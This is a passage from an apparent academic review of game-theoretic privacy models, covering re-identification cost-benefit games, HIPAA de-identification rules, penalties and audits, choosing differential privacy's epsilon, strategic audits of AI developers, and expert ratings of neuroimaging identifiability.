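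Of the models described so far, those that build on differential privacy are least affected by a wrong assumption about the adversary's prior, because differential privacy's guarantee holds for any prior. Shokri's joint program keeps that guarantee even if its lower bound on the adversary's error fails. Persuasive privacy's guarantee holds only for the priors that the releaser chose to cover.

In the location game, an adversary with a wrong prior guesses less accurately on average, which is good for the user. In the re-identification games, a mistaken belief can be bad for the patient, because an adversary who overestimates its chances may attack a record that the hospital thought would be unprofitable to attack. For example, an adversary who believed that 40 people instead of 96 matched the record of the woman in ZIP code 38363 would expect to earn $7.50 from an attack that costs $4, so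 it would attack. It would then have about a 1 in 96 chance of naming the right person.

In the other 95 it would name someone else. The search data test produced 93 correct matches and 1,118 wrong ones, and an employer or newspaper that acted on the wrong ones would harm people whose records it had never seen. The re-identification games treat naming the wrong person as a failed attack that costs the adversary money and the releaser nothing, so they leave out this harm.

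## Decisions the equilibria can inform

The table lists five decisions for which researchers have computed or proposed an equilibrium. The published accounts consist of simulations, worked examples and one piece of software. None of them identifies an office or company that made any of these decisions by solving a game.

| Decision | Who would make it | What the model needs | What exists so far |
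|---|---|---|---|
| How much detail to release in health or genomic records | Hospital, data repository | Value of the data; adversary's gain, cost and chance of success | Case studies; a version in free software |
| Penalties, audits and access terms | Repository, regulator | The same, plus the chance of detecting an attack | Penalties and monitoring in use, but no sign that anyone derived them from a game |
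| Size of ε | Statistics office, research institute | Harm that participants fear, accuracy target, budget | Worked examples |
| Audit plan for an AI developer | Regulator, independent auditor | Size and importance of each harm, developer's costs, effect of noise on detection | Simulated audits |
| Whether a simple rule is good enough | Anyone who uses one | The same as for the best release | Comparisons on test data |

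### What the US rule leaves to an expert

HIPAA's Safe Harbor list is the same whoever will receive the data, whereas the expert route depends on the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone. The expert must find that risk "very small" and document the analysis, but the US health department, HHS, sets no numerical threshold, minimum group size or method. Wan and colleagues argue that a rule based on what a reasonable adversary can do justifies their re-identification game.

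HHS accepts that the price of outside data affects re-identification risk. Voter registration lists are free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert may judge the same data riskier in North Carolina. At the 2015 study's values, an attack on a record that matches 75 people earns $4 on average. Someone who had to buy the Wisconsin list would need more than 3,750 such records to recover the price. Some experts certify a data set only for a limited period, which suits a model whose results change with the price of an attack.

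HHS guidance also does not allow the usefulness of the data to decide whether a release meets the standard, so an expert could not defend the basic version of the game, which accepts some attacks in exchange for more detailed data. The No-Attack version fits the rule better because the hospital uses the value of the data only to choose among releases that already deter the adversary. But the rule concerns whether a recipient *could* identify someone, and a recipient who finds an attack unprofitable may still be able to carry it out. An expert would be wise to report the chance that an attack would succeed if attempted, which is at most 1 in 75 at that study's values.

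Slobogin and colleagues review more than 60 articles from Vanderbilt's GetPreCiSe centre, where much of the work on these games took place. The games have come closest to practical use in a version built into the ARX software, which its developers tested on 30,000 census records under various assumptions about attacks and payoffs. Slobogin and colleagues mention no repository or agency that has adopted a game-based release policy.

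The All of Us Research Program is a large repository that gives researchers access to individual genetic and health data. Before sharing the data of 329,084 participants, it coarsened their locations, removed publicly reported events and randomised dates. It then estimated each participant's risk from an intruder who already knows that the person took part. For 95 per cent of participants, the risk was below a threshold that US agencies use, although the risk was higher for some racial, ethnic and gender groups. The calculation models the adversary in detail, but this adversary doesn't weigh gains against costs.

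### Penalties, audits and access agreements

The 2015 game has no penalty for the adversary, but it is easy to add one. Let G be the gain from a successful attack, c its cost, s the chance that the releaser detects an attempt and F the penalty. An attack on a record that matches n people now earns G/n − c − sF on average, so the adversary stays away when

n ≥ G/(c + sF).

The expected penalty sF has the same effect as raising the attack cost by that amount. Suppose G is $300 and the releaser catches one attempt in 50, with a penalty of $1,000, so sF is $20. The table compares this with a releaser who notices only successful attacks, for instance when a name appears in public. For that releaser, the penalty reduces the gain instead of raising the cost, and the required group size is (G − sF)/c.

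| Expected penalty | Group needed if an attack costs $4 | Group needed if an attack costs $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 750 |
| $20 for each attempt | 13 | 15 |
| $20 for each success | 70 | 700 |

Penalising all attempts works much better than penalising only successful ones, because most attempts fail. It also protects the releaser against cheaper attacks, since the penalty makes up most of the adversary's cost. To detect attempts, a repository probably has to keep the data on its own system and monitor what recipients do there. All of Us has strong authentication, monitoring and penalties for misuse.

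The same formula gives the lowest detection rate that deters an attack, s = (G/n − c)/F. With groups of 20, a repository has to catch 1.1 per cent of attempts if the penalty is $1,000, but only 0.11 per cent if it is $10,000. It has to commit to that rate, because once recipients stop attacking, it would otherwise have a reason to drop audits that cost money and find nothing.

HIPAA does not penalize most recipients for re-identifying data, because its Privacy Rule no longer restricts data that a hospital has properly de-identified. HHS allows hospitals to require a data use agreement that forbids re-identification, but does not make one mandatory under either de-identification method. Where agreements exist, the penalties may be too weak. Slobogin and colleagues describe a study of agreements that punish violations by withdrawing access, often for only a few months, on the assumption that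 data soon lose their scientific value. The study found that the impact factors of publications based on genetic data sets fell by only about 10 per cent a year. If the value of access falls at the same rate, a three-month ban removes about 2.6 per cent of it, and a ban would have to last about six and a half years to remove half. The agreements also do not deter thieves or others who never signed them.

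### Choosing epsilon by costs and benefits

In *Differential Privacy*, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) noted that experiments had used values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without justification. They proposed choosing ε by balancing the interests of an analyst, who wants an accurate result within a budget, against those of participants, who join only if the payment covers their added risk.

Let E be what a person expects to lose from the study even without taking part, for example because an insurer might find out anyway that they smoke. Joining multiplies this expected loss by at most e^ε, so a payment of (e^ε − 1) · E is enough. With N participants and a budget B,

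(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B.

The analyst wants to estimate the share of a population with some trait, and to be wrong by more than T with a probability of at most f. To guarantee this, it is enough that

2e^(−NT²/12) + e^(−TNε/2) ≤ f,

where the first term covers an unlucky sample and the second covers the added noise. The main example sets T and f to 0.05 and the budget to $30,000. About 20,000 participants and an ε of 0.0083 then satisfy both conditions for any E up to about $182.

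In a study of movie ratings, participants fear a leak that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would cost them $2,500, the damages US law sets for disclosing video rentals. E is therefore $0.25, and compensation for the whole study is about $40. In a study of smoking, participants see a 20 per cent chance that their insurer will raise their premium by $1,274, so E is $254.80 and no combination of N and ε works.

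The smoking study fails only narrowly. A larger sample allows a smaller ε, so by the two conditions above, total compensation can fall to about E · (2/T) · ln(1/f), or 120 times E, if the analyst recruits enough people. For the smokers this is about $30,500, so a budget 2 per cent larger would be enough with about 100,000 participants. This looks easy because the model includes no recruitment costs.

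Hsu and colleagues also argue that a private study can be cheaper than an ordinary one. They assume that an ordinary study of movie ratings would expose 1 participant in 500. With at least 115 participants, it would cost $575 in compensation, compared with $40 for the private study. The two sample sizes come from bounds that err in opposite directions. The usual sampling formula gives about 385 people and a cost of about $1,925 for the ordinary study, and about 420 people and $68 for a private one with an ε of 0.5. The private study is still cheaper, but this depends on the assumed exposure of 1 in 500, which seems far too high for a study that publishes a single average. Below about 1 in 14,000, the ordinary study would be cheaper.

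The method can also lead to a large ε. For a study with a $2 million budget that answers 10,000 questions about the same people, Hsu and colleagues find a solution with an ε of 2.3 and 870,000 participants, each paid $2.20. They add an upper limit on ε, because large values allow mechanisms that nobody would call private. If there are a million possible records, a mechanism that publishes a targeted person's true record 99 per cent of the time satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 14.

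The hardest input to obtain is E, which has to cover the most worried participant. If a flat payment is too low for people with a lot to hide, they stay out and the sample is biased. A later paper with the same main title, *Differential Privacy* (2015), avoids E by deriving ε from a confidence interval and a confidence level. For example, an office that adds Laplace noise to a count and wants to be within 10 of the truth 95 per cent of the time needs an ε of about 0.3. This ε is much easier to work out, but it doesn't account for the harm to participants. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) describes Abowd and Schmutte's approach, which treats accuracy and privacy loss as public goods and has a social planner choose ε for everyone. The planner has to know how much the whole population values each.

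In practice, the choice of ε has been less formal. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes US Census Bureau researchers on a project that used differential privacy before the census did. Using graphs of accuracy against ε, the bureau chose a value far higher than the creators of differential privacy had envisaged. There is much less research on choosing among large values of ε than on choosing among values below 1.

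### Auditing a developer who adapts

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) makes the auditor the first mover. A regulator tests an AI system for several harms, such as a high rate of false alarms for one group of people. The test data describe real people, so an audit service adds noise to the results before releasing them. The strategic player is the developer, not an adversary trying to infer a secret. The developer can see which harms the audit measures poorly and put less effort into reducing them.

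The auditor has a fixed total ε to divide among the statistics and a fixed capacity for following up on them. The visibility of harm j is η_j = π_j · α_j, where π_j is its share of the follow-up and α_j, between 0 and 1, measures how informative its statistic is after the noise. If g_j is the harm left after the developer's efforts, the developer minimises Σ η_j · g_j plus the cost of those efforts. The auditor gives each harm a weight w_j for its importance to society and minimises the "observability gap",

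Σ w_j · (1 − η_j) · g_j, summed over the harms j.

In the paper's worked example, three harms each start at 1 and have weights of 3, 1 and 1. The first two rows of the table below show the paper's plans, and the last row applies the same formulas to a more extreme plan.

| Audit plan | Visibility of each harm | Weighted harm left | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
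| More for the heaviest harm | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.97 | 2.74 |
| Everything on the heaviest harm | 0.95, 0, 0 | 3.73 | 2.09 |

Burnat and Davidson point out that their weighted plan narrows the gap by about 17 per cent. The weighted harm falls by only 5 per cent, because a harm counts for less in the gap once the auditor can see it. The last plan does better on both measures, although the auditor ignores two of the three harms and the developer does nothing about them. Even with equal weights on all three harms, ignoring one gives a smaller gap than treating them alike (1.91 against 1.98). A regulator would find it hard to announce such a plan, so the model probably needs a minimum level of attention for every harm.

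Uneven visibility makes things worse in some cases but not all. Burnat and Davidson prove that it does in a symmetric case with two harms, if the less visible harm matters at least as much to the auditor and the developer spends its whole budget. They also show that dividing the audit in proportion to the size of each harm is not always best. In their counterexample, the two harms are equally large, but one statistic becomes informative more quickly as its ε grows, and moving some of its ε to the other statistic reduces the gap.

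The algorithm starts from an initial plan, computes the developer's best response and changes the plan in small steps that reduce the gap. On simulated audits, the gap was 5 to 14 per cent smaller than with equal shares when all harms had the same weight. When the weights differed, it was 20 to 44 per cent smaller than with equal shares and 13 to 20 per cent smaller than with a plan that followed the weights. At the tightest privacy budget, all the plans did about equally well.

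Burnat and Davidson describe differentially private audits of AI harms as a future possibility, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond to audit plans in this way. The auditor also has to know the developer's costs and budget, which the developer has an incentive to misstate. Burnat and Davidson warn that regulators with little technical capacity may be unable to use the method.

### The rules that offices use instead

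Many US state and federal agencies withhold or merge counts that fall below a fixed size. Applying these thresholds requires no estimate of anyone's gains or costs, and an official can check compliance by counting. A hospital that estimates its own V, L and c can choose values that justify the release it wanted, but a releaser cannot adjust a fixed threshold this way. HHS says it meant Safe Harbor to be a simple method, and does not expect hospitals that use it to assume that every recipient has a specialist's skills.

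A game can still reveal the assumptions behind a threshold. Without penalties, a minimum group size of 10 deters only adversaries whose gain from a successful attack is at most ten times the cost of an attack. That limit is $40 if an attack costs $4, and $4 if it costs 40 cents.

A hospital can also solve a game just to find out how much a simple rule gives up compared with the game's solution. On the census records, Safe Harbor uses 14.3 per cent of the available coarsening steps by Wan and colleagues' measure, and the No-Attack release uses 4.1 per cent, which suggests that Safe Harbor loses real detail. In the Lausanne location test, by contrast, hiding among nearest neighbours gave up nothing under the loosest caps. These comparisons are only as reliable as the model of the adversary.

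Where no threshold applies, offices can turn to expert ratings. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, rated 34 kinds of brain-imaging data so that researchers can talk with lawyers and data protection officers about sharing them. The experts first listed data types and scored the risk of each from 1 to 5, but some scored the chance of naming a person and others the chance of telling one person's scan from another's. They then rated the two chances separately and settled doubtful cases in online groups of four to seven.

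The raters classed only one type of brain data, unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, as identifiable, because software can reconstruct the face and match it to photographs. They classed another 20 types as distinctive, which means the data can single someone out but are hard to link to a name. They rated the remaining 13 as unlikely to do either. Pernet and colleagues conclude that 38 to 67 per cent of the types need only minimal restrictions, where the higher figure includes ten borderline distinctive types. The ratings cover only brains without visible abnormalities and leave out the age, sex and clinical details that usually accompany the scans. Most of the raters work with such data and benefit from sharing it.

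Ratings can be combined with games where someone has measured the chance of a successful attack. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans with the face removed, in which software still picked the right person 9.6 per cent of the time from 157 candidates, 0.8 per cent from 6,500 and 0.03 per cent from 865,000. These rates are 15 to 260 times that of a random guess, so dividing one by the number of candidates would badly understate the risk. If a success is worth $300, an attempt earns an average of $28.80, $2.40 and $0.09 before costs. If each attempt costs $4, only an adversary who had narrowed the search to a small group would make money. At 40 cents, searching 6,500 candidates would also be profitable. Pernet and colleagues expect their ratings to need periodic revision as technology and reference data change, and they could use a calculation like this to decide when.
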